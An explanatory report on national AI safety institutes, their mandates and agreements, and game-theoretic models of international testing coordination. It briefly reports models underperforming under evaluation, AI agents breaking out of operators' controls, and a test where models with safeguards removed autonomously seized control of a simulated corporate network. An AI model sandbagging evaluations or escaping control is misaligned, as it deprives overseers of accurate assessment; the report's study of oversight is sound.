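# Whether national AI safety institutes with cross-border duties can achieve efficient international coordination

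## National AI safety institutes, cross-border duties and efficient coordination

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The first two, in Britain and the United States, date from November 2023, and other governments have since followed. Companies in two countries make most of the leading models, but people use them nearly everywhere, so whether and how well a government tests a model affects people far outside its borders. Some people therefore propose giving the institutes cross-border duties, meaning tasks that serve people or governments abroad. However, each government writes its own institute's mandate (its tasks, aims and powers), and no higher authority can require it to include such duties.

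### What an institute does

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the science ministry, with over 100 technical staff. It describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Its work focuses on pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing models before developers release them to the public.

One such test, from late 2026, shows the steps. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) examines whether any of three models from the American company OpenAI could break into a well-defended company network on its own. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the institute built a simulated network called Zero Energy with the help of an American security firm, SpecterOps. The network belonged to a fictional company with commercial research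 to protect, and the builders left no deliberate way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards so that it could measure their abilities without refusals affecting the results. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details, and its goal was to seize administrative control of the research systems.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newest model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. No human defenders watched the network, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI had intended, so the results provide little evidence about how likely a criminal with the public version would be to get into a guarded network.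 OpenAI replied, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter safeguards.

OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before AISI published its results. When they came out, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

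Unlike a regulator, AISI doesn't set binding rules or punish firms that break them. It says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", and it receives models under voluntary agreements with the companies. The American institute works similarly. It and two security agencies issued ten practices for handling AI agents that break out of their operators' controls, all of them voluntary according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The European Union's AI Office is the exception, since it both evaluates models and enforces the EU's AI Act, with powers to request information and apply sanctions.

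*AI Safety Institutes*, a mid-2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, lists three main functions for the institutes: evaluating AI systems, doing basic safety research and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. All three produce knowledge, so an institute without legal powers makes people safer only when somebody else acts on its findings, whether a developer who fixes a model or an organisation that strengthens its defences. Most cross-border duties are therefore about information: what to look for, whom to tell and whose findings to trust.

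### The Network and its members

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten countries besides Britain, often set up with British help. The British body was originally called the AI Safety Institute. The American one was first called the US AI Safety Institute, then CAISI, and since autumn 2026 has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

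Governments announced an international network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. It was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

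### Why testing spills over borders

A spillover is a gain or loss that one country's safety effort causes in another. A second example comes from SecureBio, a private evaluator that tested GPT-6.2 Astra for biological misuse before its release (SecureBio, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*). SecureBio received access on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. With the classifiers, a layer of protection outside the model, switched off, an early variant rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all, and released the model publicly on 17 November.

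If the repair went into the released model, as the sequence suggests, users in Nairobi gained from it as much as users in Boston, and none of them paid for the test. The gain was modest because every variant with full production safeguards had already refused the task, so the repair improved only a second line of defence. Still, the mechanism is general. One evaluator finds a fault, the developer fixes it once, and everybody gets the fixed model.

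The harm from an untested fault can also cross borders. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education across many countries, so a single vulnerability can cause failures in all of them at once. Safety efforts can themselves cause losses. A published attack method helps attackers abroad as well as defenders, and strict rules in one country may push a firm to move to a laxer one.

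Cross-border duties matter most for benefits that reach other countries only if somebody passes them on. A repair inside the model benefits people abroad automatically, but a warning reaches only the people it is sent to. The advice that followed the Zero Energy test was for British organisations. Foreigners could read the published results, but no British body was responsible for checking whether a hospital in Seoul or a bank in Toronto had done so.

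The countries are also in unequal positions. A model's home state is the country where its developer is based, and a host state is one where people use the model or are harmed by it. Of the notable models of 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. Britain "is not home to any major AI developers", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. It is a host state that tests other countries' products, and it spends more on this than the United States, the main home state in the Network. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the US centre's allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's budget. That comparison overstates the gap by an unknown amount because it leaves out other American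 bodies that work on AI security, such as the National Security Agency's centre.

### Six duties towards foreigners

Proposals for cross-border duties tend to run together tasks that differ a good deal in what they cost and whom they help.

- An institute can count foreign harm when it sets priorities. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to settle early which decision their work will inform, and for whom. If "for whom" means the home public alone, a risk that falls mainly abroad drops down the list. The British institute's early mission was wider than that: to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.
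- It can test for risks specific to other countries. Users can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was rare in its training data, as Bengio and colleagues note. An institute that tests only in English will miss this, and speakers of that language will bear the consequences.
- It can share results. AISI includes "sharing findings with allies" among its tasks, which is narrower than sharing them with everyone. Canada's institute argues for openness about aims and methods, but would hold back test data on weapons or cyberattacks and details of how to defeat safeguards.
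- It can give warning. Sharing a report in due course is compatible with telling nobody in time. A duty to warn means approaching the government at risk, unasked, while it can still do something.
- It can test on request. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that he was opening up AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). One government chose this task by itself, and the same government could drop it.
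- It can accept other institutes' tests instead of repeating them, an arrangement known as mutual recognition. This requires results that mean the same thing in both countries. The Network's first guidance document, completed in July 2026, deals with that groundwork: how to choose benchmarks, fix test settings and score answers so that evaluations become comparable.

Sharing a finished report takes little effort, and the main risk is a leak. Testing for another country's risks takes time from expert staff, whom every institute finds hard to hire. Accepting another country's test results saves money but gives up an independent check. A government might therefore accept some of these duties and refuse others, so evidence that institutes share reports is weak evidence that they would test for each other's risks.

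### What "efficient" means

A government usually delegates decisions about such tests to an agent, here an institute, rather than leaving them to ministers, and tells the agent what to care about. Part of that instruction is the cross-border weight, w, which sets how much the institute counts another country's gains relative to those of its own country. At w = 0 it ignores the other country's gains, and at w = 1 it counts them equally.

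For example, two neighbouring households have a shared rat problem. A pest controller's visit costs the household that books it £60 and is worth £40 to each household, because the rats move freely between the gardens.

| Who books a visit | Household A | Household B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| A only | −£20 | +£40 | £20 |
| Both | +£20 | +£20 | £40 |

Each household books nothing, because the £60 cost exceeds its own £40 benefit. This is the non-cooperative outcome, in which each does what is best for itself, given what the other does. The efficient outcome is the one with the largest total gain, which here is two visits and a gain of £40.

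Now suppose that each household leaves the decision to a caretaker. A caretaker with cross-border weight w values a visit at 40 + 40w pounds and books one if w is at least one half. Two caretakers with weights at least that high would produce the efficient outcome. But the households write the instructions, and each is £20 better off telling its caretaker to ignore the neighbours, whatever the other household does. Both set w at 0 and the rats stay, because the households face the same problem in writing the instructions as they did in booking visits themselves.

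The result depends on the caretakers ignoring each other. If B's caretaker would book a visit only after seeing that A's caretaker was generous, A would have a selfish reason to appoint a generous one. Strategic delegation means choosing an agent whose aims differ from one's own because of how others will respond to that agent. It can also give a reason to appoint a tough agent, who can extract concessions from a soft one.

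Arguments about the institutes use "efficient" in three senses, and switching between them causes much confusion. Often the word means only that nobody duplicates work. The OECD essay uses it this way when it suggests that institutes might divide up testing by region or subject. The savings could be real. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and ten institutes have little reason to build one each. But avoiding duplication is not enough, since institutes that run no tests also achieve it. Some repetition is also useful, because current tests miss dangerous abilities and models sometimes perform worse under evaluation than elsewhere.

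Efficiency can also mean the right total amount of safety effort, the point at which the burdens of one more test would outweigh its benefits for all countries combined. In the rat example, that point is two visits.

Economists more often call an outcome efficient when no change could help one party without hurting another. This standard is weaker than it looks. In the middle row of the table, A alone books a visit. A second visit, booked by B, would leave B £20 worse off, so no change suits both households and the outcome counts as efficient, even though it yields only half of the possible total. If A pays B £30 to book the second visit, both end up £10 better off. Governments could pay each other in model access, seconded staff or computing time, and where such payments are possible, the efficient outcome meets both standards. Without them, an arrangement can meet the weaker standard and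 still include far too little testing.

### The costs of coordinating

More coordination is not better in itself. Bengio and colleagues say that without it countries find it harder to deal with harm that crosses borders, firms that relocate to avoid strict rules, and incompatible standards. But they also say that coordination constrains national sovereignty and reduces experimentation with different rules. Negotiations among countries with divergent priorities can take a long time, they add, and common frameworks leave each country less room to suit its own culture, economy and institutions.

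They give no figures for these costs, which surely differ by duty. Sending an ally a finished report hardly affects a country's sovereignty, whereas accepting a foreign test in place of its own affects it directly. The loss of experimentation matters especially because nobody yet knows how to test well. Institutes that use different methods can discover which ones work, rather than all missing the same problems because they share one method.

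A common interest is not always enough to produce cooperation, though supporters of cooperation sometimes write as though it were. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that all nations and companies have an interest in sharing certain safety information, even when they regard themselves as competitors. That may well be true, but both households in the example also had an interest in two visits, and neither booked one.

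If each government picks its institute's mandate in its own interest, how much of the possible joint gain do the countries realise? Let N be the countries' total gain when every institute considers only its own country, E the total in the efficient outcome after subtracting coordination costs, and C the total under the mandates that governments actually choose. The share realised is then (C − N) / (E − N). For the households, where coordinating costs nothing, the share is 0 with no visits, 1/2 with one visit and 1 with two. In other settings, it could be negative if delegation made matters worse.

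## What the institutes' mandates and agreements require across borders

The share of the joint gain that countries realise depends on the mandates their governments have written. These mandates differ in legal weight: Britain's is a policy paper, the American one is a list of tasks on a government web page, and the European Union's rests partly on statute. Each government could have required its institute to do something for foreigners, permitted it to, or left the matter out.

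An institute's mandate is limited evidence of what it does. An institute can neglect a duty that its government wrote down, and it can help foreigners when its mandate neither requires nor forbids it. The wording is better evidence of what an institute could stop doing without breaking a promise.

### Three mandates and a bill

Britain's mandate goes furthest. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government policy paper that founded the institute, commits it to sharing the results of its evaluations and research with other countries where developers will deploy advanced models, provided it can do so "safely, securely and appropriately". The paper doesn't define "appropriately" or set out how a foreign government could ask for a decision. If Kenya's government hears nothing about a model, it can't tell whether the institute found nothing or withheld its findings.

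The promise may have narrowed since, because AISI's current task of sharing findings with allies leaves out many countries where people use these models. The OECD's register entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), updated in July, still lists international coordination among the institute's roles, but this description is too general to show whether the promise has narrowed.

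The institute's original mission covered "the UK and humanity", but some of the details favour the UK. The UK government chose four areas for early tests: misuse by criminals and other attackers, harm to society, weak safeguards, and loss of human control over AI systems. A test for loss of control is useful to every country, but harm to society varies with language and politics, and the government planned to build on British research programmes to study it. It also hoped that the institute would make Britain a global hub for safety research and speed up the adoption of AI at home. None of this makes the work less useful abroad, but a government that gave fairly little weight to other countries' interests could have written the same paper.

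The American mandate also has an international part, but its purpose is different. The US centre evaluates AI capabilities that may threaten national security, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a web page of NIST, the standards agency that houses it. The centre assesses American and adversary AI systems, and looks for backdoors in the adversary systems. The page lists the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies as bodies the centre coordinates with, but no foreign institutes. The centre's task abroad is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure American dominance of international standards.

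The US centre's instructions go beyond a cross-border weight of zero, since they require it to oppose some measures foreign governments might take to protect themselves. Foreigners lose nothing if those measures are unnecessary, but the Americans decide which ones are. The centre's work can still help people abroad. It assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and foreign firms considering the model can use the assessment if they have access to it. By November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its mandate contains no duty to foreigners, so stopping did not breach one.

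The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) requires the EU AI Office to cooperate internationally. In line with Union positions, the Office must promote the Union's approach to trustworthy AI, contribute to international cooperation on AI governance and help carry out international agreements on AI rules. The Office could meet these duties just by attending conferences, without testing anything for countries outside the Union or telling them about any faults.

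Less is public about several of the other bodies. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) describe Japan's institute as evaluating models and developing standards, Singapore's as doing research and Canada's as evaluating. They found no regulatory powers in the British, American and Japanese institutes, and they count cooperation, including international coordination, among the core functions of all three. They had too little information to judge how closely the Singaporean and Canadian institutes resembled those three. Their overview dates from October 2024, and a label such as "evaluations" doesn't specify on whose behalf an institute evaluates.

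The US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill that has not yet become law, would give the American centre a legal basis in place of a web page, and a clause on work with foreign institutes. The three mandates and the bill compare on the six duties as follows.

| Duty | British founding paper | US centre's present mandate | US bill | EU founding decision and evaluation article |
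|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count foreign harm | Part of the mission | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Test for risks specific to other countries | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent outside the Union |
| Share results | Promised, with conditions | Absent | Permitted, except with adversaries | General cooperation only |
| Warn a government at risk | Absent | Absent | Permitted as information sharing | Absent outside the Union |
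| Test on request | Absent | Absent | Permitted as collaboration | Absent outside the Union |
| Accept other institutes' tests | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Two cells in the table need explaining. British ministers expected evaluations to serve as an early warning system for governments and companies, but they gave the institute no duty to approach any particular foreign government. The prime minister did offer AISI's expertise to other countries, but he made the offer in a speech in November 2026, three years after the founding paper.

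Sharing results, the least demanding duty, has the most support, while nobody has accepted a duty to test for risks that fall on other countries. One would expect this if governments wrote mandates in their own interest, but it is weak evidence that they did. A more innocent explanation is that hardly any government tests existed in 2023, so ministers had little reason to write rules for recognising each other's.

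### Testing by consent in Britain and the United States

A cross-border duty is of little use if the institute can't access the model. Leading companies had pledged priority access to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the predecessor of Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI), but when the UK government founded AISI, it undertook only to "seek" the same access for it. AISI still has no legal power to compel a company, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that giving it one would take legislation. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and 17 days passed before access resumed.

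The founding paper also states that the British institute does not certify any system as safe and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. A foreign government that relied on the institute's tests would therefore still have to make its own judgment about a system, which requires some expertise.

The American centre also depends on developers' consent. In May 2026, under its previous name, CAISI, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers had often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the parties renegotiated to fit the centre's new instructions from the commerce secretary. One of their stated purposes is to help the American government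 understand the state of international AI competition, so a company that hands over a model on those terms may reasonably expect the results to stay within that government.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 kept the system voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order directs agencies to set up a framework in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

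A bill introduced on 10 November by two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would go further by requiring developers to submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency would have 30 days to examine them and could take another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, unless the government missed its deadline. The United States, as home state, could then hold back a dangerous model before it was released in any country. But foreign institutes would presumably find it harder to get test results from an intelligence agency than from a standards body.

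### How the EU can demand access

The EU AI Office has the power that AISI lacks. The AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the Union, wherever they have their headquarters, so it covers American and Chinese developers that offer models there. The Office's power to evaluate such models dates from 2 August 2026, according to *Article 92* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online guide to the Act. The European Commission's own edition of *Article 92* sets out the main steps, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added detailed rules in July 2026.

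1. The Office normally starts by asking the developer for information. A developer that doesn't answer, or whose answer is incomplete or misleading, risks a fine, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.
2. If the answers are insufficient to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, the Office may evaluate the model itself. It may also do so to investigate "systemic risks at Union level", in particular after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.
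3. Before demanding access, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. This step is optional.
4. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months. The developer can object to the choice.
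5. The Commission then issues a decision requesting access. It must state the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusal. The access can include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that host it, up to everything that the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.
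6. If the Commission suspects an infringement, it can open proceedings that may end in a fine. It must give the developer at least 21 days to reply to its preliminary findings. Where there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement, it can act before opening proceedings, and one of the measures available is to keep the model off the EU market.

This is far more than AISI can do, and the Commission can do it to companies on another continent. A host state with a large enough market can give itself the power to test foreign products without the home state's agreement.

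The Commission can demand access only to check compliance with EU law or to investigate risks to the Union. If a model's safeguards failed only in Swahili and the harm fell on people in Kenya and Tanzania, that would hardly count as a systemic risk at Union level, so the Office could act only if the developer had also broken the Act. No institute combines Britain's wider mission with the EU's stronger power.

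People outside the Union may still benefit, depending on the remedy. If an EU evaluation leads a developer to repair a model that it sells everywhere, Kenyans get the repaired version too. If the Commission instead keeps the model off the EU market, that protects only Europeans. Kenyans might even be worse off if the developer then concentrates on the markets that remain open.

Foreign governments also have no automatic right to what the evaluators learn. Under its July rules, the European Commission may not disclose business secrets from its proceedings unless those rules or the Act allow it, and outside experts must keep sensitive material confidential. The rules on independence could also complicate cooperation. If AISI's voluntary agreements with the companies count as contracts, the Commission would have to treat them as a factor against appointing AISI staff to test the same companies'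 models.

Within the Union, by contrast, the Office tests on behalf of 27 countries, and it is as responsible for a risk that falls mainly on Estonia as for one that falls on Germany. The member states achieved this by giving a common institution legal powers, which no government has given the Network.

### What the institutes have promised each other

The British and American institutes made the first formal agreement, a memorandum of understanding, in April 2024. According to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*, they agreed to develop tests for advanced models together. They also planned to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and to explore exchanging staff. Both governments committed to seeking similar agreements with other countries.

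It was a cautious start. Because the model was publicly accessible, neither institute had to show the other anything a company had entrusted to it before release, when a warning would be most valuable. A memorandum of understanding is also a weak constraint, since governments ordinarily use one to record their intentions without creating legal obligations. Either side can usually let the work lapse without facing a court or a penalty. ITPro's account includes no special terms for breach or withdrawal.

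Britain and Canada renewed a similar partnership, first announced in May 2024, on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits the two governments to establishing regular exchanges on AI capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, and an outsider could in principle check whether these take place. The governments promise only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which a single meeting would satisfy. Joint testing was therefore still only under consideration more than two years after the first partnership.

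They also plan to work on compatible standards that would allow "recognition" of good security practices. This is the closest either agreement comes to mutual recognition, but it still falls short, because agreeing that a company follows sound practices is easier than accepting a foreign institute's finding that a particular model can't help someone build a weapon.

For sensitive reports, the two governments will use the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. This makes sense because the alliance already has procedures for handling secrets, but it also restricts who hears about the worst problems. Six of the Network's ten members, including Japan and Kenya, are outside the Five Eyes. If a duty to warn relied on these channels, warnings would reach only the alliance's members, even though the harm would occur wherever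 people use the model.

The Cabinet Office announced no penalty for breaking a promise and no procedure for leaving. If one side stopped sharing, the other's obvious remedy would be to stop too. That may be enough between Britain, which contributes expertise in testing, and Canada, which contributes research. A country without an institute would have to rely on goodwill because it has nothing to withhold.

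### What the American bill would change

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act in the US House on 18 June 2026 with four co-sponsors. The House science committee approved it unanimously a week later (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September, though Obernolte thought a combined package might get a vote in December.

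Under the clause on international work in the 16 June text, the centre's director "may share information, collaborate, and participate in talent exchanges" with similar bodies abroad, except those in countries that American law classes as foreign adversaries, including China. The clause would not require the director to cooperate with anyone, and nothing in the centre's present mandate forbids cooperation with allies. The clause would therefore mainly help a director who wanted to cooperate justify doing so.

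Other parts of the bill would give a director reasons to do so. The centre *must* evaluate American and adversary systems and assess how they compare. The bill's special hiring rules would let it pay more than the usual government rates, but for no more than 15 technical experts. The bill authorises $20 million a year, twice the centre's 2026 funding. Obernolte called that insufficient for the centre's responsibilities and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million, but withdrew it. With so few specialists, any day spent on a foreign government's request would take time from work that Congress had ordered.

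The commerce secretary would have to report to Congress every year on the centre's budget, goals and staffing gaps, and on how American AI compares with that of adversaries. The report would not have to cover cooperation with foreign institutes, such as whether the centre had warned South Korea about a fault.

The confidentiality clause would keep a company's information out of the public domain unless the company agreed to release it, and would bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using it to regulate that company, but it doesn't mention foreign governments. If the centre passed a developer's information to the EU AI Office, which is both a regulator and a member of the Network, the clause would not stop the Office from using it against the developer. American companies submit their models voluntarily, so they could make their cooperation conditional on the centre sharing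 nothing with the EU. A ban on regulatory use that also bound foreign recipients would solve this, but it would require an agreement with the EU because Congress can't impose one on it unilaterally.

The bill came from a wider draft that takes a more active approach to foreign relations. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a plan for coalitions with like-minded governments, again excluding China, that would promote American standards, support joint research and share advice on cybersecurity. A separate US Senate bill also has a section on international coalitions to align standards. Common standards would make it easier for one institute to use another's results, so this work could eventually help people in other countries. But neither this work nor the House bill would oblige the US centre to test for a risk that falls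 outside the United States, and the House bill's permission to share would expire with the rest of the bill after five years.

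## Models in which two governments choose their institutes' mandates

Self-interest might explain why no government has told its institute to test for other countries' risks, but a self-interested government could still gain from appointing a generous institute if that drew more effort out of the institute's foreign partner. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps to work out when that would happen.

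### A worked example

The example is an illustration and its numbers are invented. Two countries each have an institute that decides how much effort, x, to put into safety testing. Country i, whose partner is country j, gains

u_i = b·x_i + s·x_j + g·x_i·x_j − x_i²/2

Here b is the value to a country of a unit of its own effort, and s, the spillover, is the value to it of a unit of its partner's effort. The last term is the cost, which rises faster than effort because an institute does the easy tests first and then runs short of staff. The number g measures how much one institute's effort changes the value of the other's. Let b = 2 and s = 1.

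Each institute maximises u_i + w_i·u_j, where u_i is its own country's gain, u_j is the other country's gain, and w_i is the cross-border weight in its mandate. The two governments first choose their weights at the same time. The institutes see both weights and then choose their efforts. Each government cares only about its own country's gain.

Suppose first that g = 0, so that neither institute's effort affects the value of the other's. An institute keeps adding effort until the last unit costs as much as the institute thinks it is worth. That unit costs x_i and is worth 2 at home plus 1 abroad, with the foreign part multiplied by w_i. The institute therefore chooses x_i = 2 + w_i. Putting both efforts into the formula for the country's gain leaves

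u_i = 4 + w_j − w_i²/2

A government's own weight appears only as a cost, and its partner's weight only as a benefit. The table gives country A's gain first.

| | B chooses w = 0 | B chooses w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses w = 0 | 4, 4 | 5, 3.5 |
| A chooses w = 1 | 3.5, 5 | 4.5, 4.5 |

A and B are each better off choosing 0 whatever the other does, so both end up with 4 when they could have had 4.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Delegation has moved it from the choice of efforts to the choice of mandates, as it did for the two households and their caretakers.

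### When efforts reinforce or replace each other

If g is not zero, an institute's best effort depends on its partner's effort: x_i = 2 + w_i + g(1 + w_i)x_j. When one institute does more, the other also does more if g is positive (economists call the efforts strategic complements) and does less if g is negative (strategic substitutes).

When a government changes its institute's weight, it now also changes the foreign institute's behaviour. Suppose it raises w_i just enough for its own institute to add one small unit of effort.

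1. At home, the extra unit brings b + g·x_j − x_i. The institute's own rule for choosing effort makes this equal to −w_i(s + g·x_j). It is a loss whenever w_i is positive, because a generous institute has already gone past the point that suits its own country.
2. The foreign institute responds by changing its effort by g(1 + w_j), and each unit of that is worth s + g·x_i to country i.
3. At the best weight the two effects cancel, so w_i(s + g·x_j) = g(1 + w_j)(s + g·x_i).
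4. The countries are identical, so both choose the same weight and effort. The brackets containing s then drop out, leaving w = g(1 + w), or w = g/(1 − g).

The weight that a selfish government chooses therefore has the same sign as g.

| | g = 0.25 | g = 0 | g = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight each government chooses | 1/3 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Effort if both weights are 0 | 2.67 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Effort at the chosen weights | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
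| Efficient effort | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gain per country if both weights are 0 | 6.22 | 4 | 2.88 |
| Gain per country at the chosen weights | 7.44 | 4 | 2.81 |
| Efficient gain per country | 9 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Share of the possible improvement realised | 44% | 0% | −56% |

When the institutes' work is complementary, governments give their institutes some concern for foreigners without any treaty, and one government would do so even if the other did not. If A chooses a weight of about 0.26 on foreigners while B stays at 0, A's gain rises from 6.22 to 6.32, and B's rises to 7.02. But selfish governments stop at a weight of one third, because beyond that point the partner's response no longer makes up for what they give up. They therefore miss more than half of the possible improvement.

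When the institutes' efforts are substitutes, each government wants an institute that counts the other country's gains as losses, because such an institute does less and so pushes the foreign one to do more. Both governments do this, and both end up worse off. Even an agreement never to put a negative weight on the other country's gains would raise each government's payoff from 2.81 to 2.88.

Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, compared the success of people with different preferences in a setting where nobody chooses the weights. Here too, whether altruism or selfishness won depended on whether people's actions were complements or substitutes. More concern for each other lowers everyone's gain in some games, according to *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, but not at a stable equilibrium of a symmetric game. An equilibrium is stable, roughly, if small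 departures from it die out, and all the equilibria in the table are stable.

When two institutes look for the same fault in the same model, their efforts are substitutes, because once one finds the fault and the developer repairs it, the other's search is worth little. Building test networks such as Zero Energy is similar if the institutes can share them. Searches for different faults are close to g = 0, since each repair helps both countries whatever the other institute finds.

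Complements are harder to find, but they exist. A measurement is more useful when other institutes measure in the same way, and the Network's guidance on comparable evaluations is meant to help them do so. An institute with access to secret knowledge about weapons and one whose staff speak Swahili could together build a test that neither could build alone. Defences can also be complements if attackers use weakly protected computers in one country to attack another.

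Nobody has measured g for any of these tasks. The institutes' main work, testing the same few leading models before release, looks closest to substitutes, though less so while tests still miss dangerous abilities and a second test can find something new. If the work is substitutable, dividing up the subjects saves money and also moves g from below zero towards zero, so governments lose the incentive to hold their institutes back but gain no incentive to make them generous.

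### Reciprocal mandates

A government could write a reciprocal mandate instead of fixing the weight w. Its institute would then set w = 1 while the partner's institute has w = 1, and w = 0 otherwise.

If both mandates use the obvious wording, the weights are undetermined. Both could be 1 or both could be 0, because each institute's weight depends on the other's. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues discuss this circularity in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* and solve it by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment instead of on what the other side finally does. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else. Lawyers know each other's type, so two flexible lawyers cooperate, and neither spouse can gain by switching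 to a tough one.

A mandate can copy the flexible lawyer by telling the institute to count its partner's gains equally if the partner's mandate contains the same clause, and to ignore them otherwise. At g = 0, two governments with this clause get 4.5 each. If one government replaces the clause with a fixed weight of w = 0, the other institute's weight also drops to 0, and the government that switched gets 4. Any other fixed weight would give it 4 or less. Keeping the clause is therefore an equilibrium, even though each government is as self-interested as before.

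The old outcome also remains an equilibrium. If the partner's mandate sets w = 0, adopting the clause changes nothing and both stay at 4. But the clause never does worse than a plain w = 0 against any mandate in the example. A government's main reasons to refuse it would have to come from outside the model, such as the difficulty of checking whether the partner complies.

The clause also works when efforts interact. At g = 0.25, a government gets 9 by keeping the clause and at most 6.32 by leaving. At g = −0.25, it gets 3 by keeping the clause and at most 2.89 by leaving, so a modest cost of drafting and checking the clause would eliminate the advantage.

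Agreement is harder when the countries are unequal. If g = 0 again, but a unit of A's testing is worth 1 to B and a unit of B's is worth only 0.5 to A, full reciprocity raises B's gain from 4 to 4.88 and lowers A's from 3 to 2.75, so A refuses. A would accept a reciprocal weight of 0.25, which leaves it slightly better off, or full reciprocity with a large enough payment from B. A home state with a strong institute could be in A's position towards a host state with a weak one. This may not describe the United States and Britain, because Britain's institute has a much larger budget and finds faults in American models.

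Kalai and colleagues also prove a much more general result for two players with full information. Any feasible combination of payoffs can be an equilibrium outcome of some game of voluntary commitments, provided that each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself by acting alone. Commitments are voluntary in the sense that players are free to make none. The result is encouraging about the mandates governments could write, but it doesn't help predict which ones they will write, because the possible equilibria include bad outcomes as well as good ones.

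### Public, secret and renegotiated mandates

Economists reached the first such results by studying owners who hire managers, where the manager's contract corresponds to a mandate. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) study games that players delegate to agents under contracts everybody can see. They show that any Pareto optimal outcome, one in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, can become the only equilibrium. Public mandates can therefore, in principle, produce efficiency without a higher authority to enforce it.

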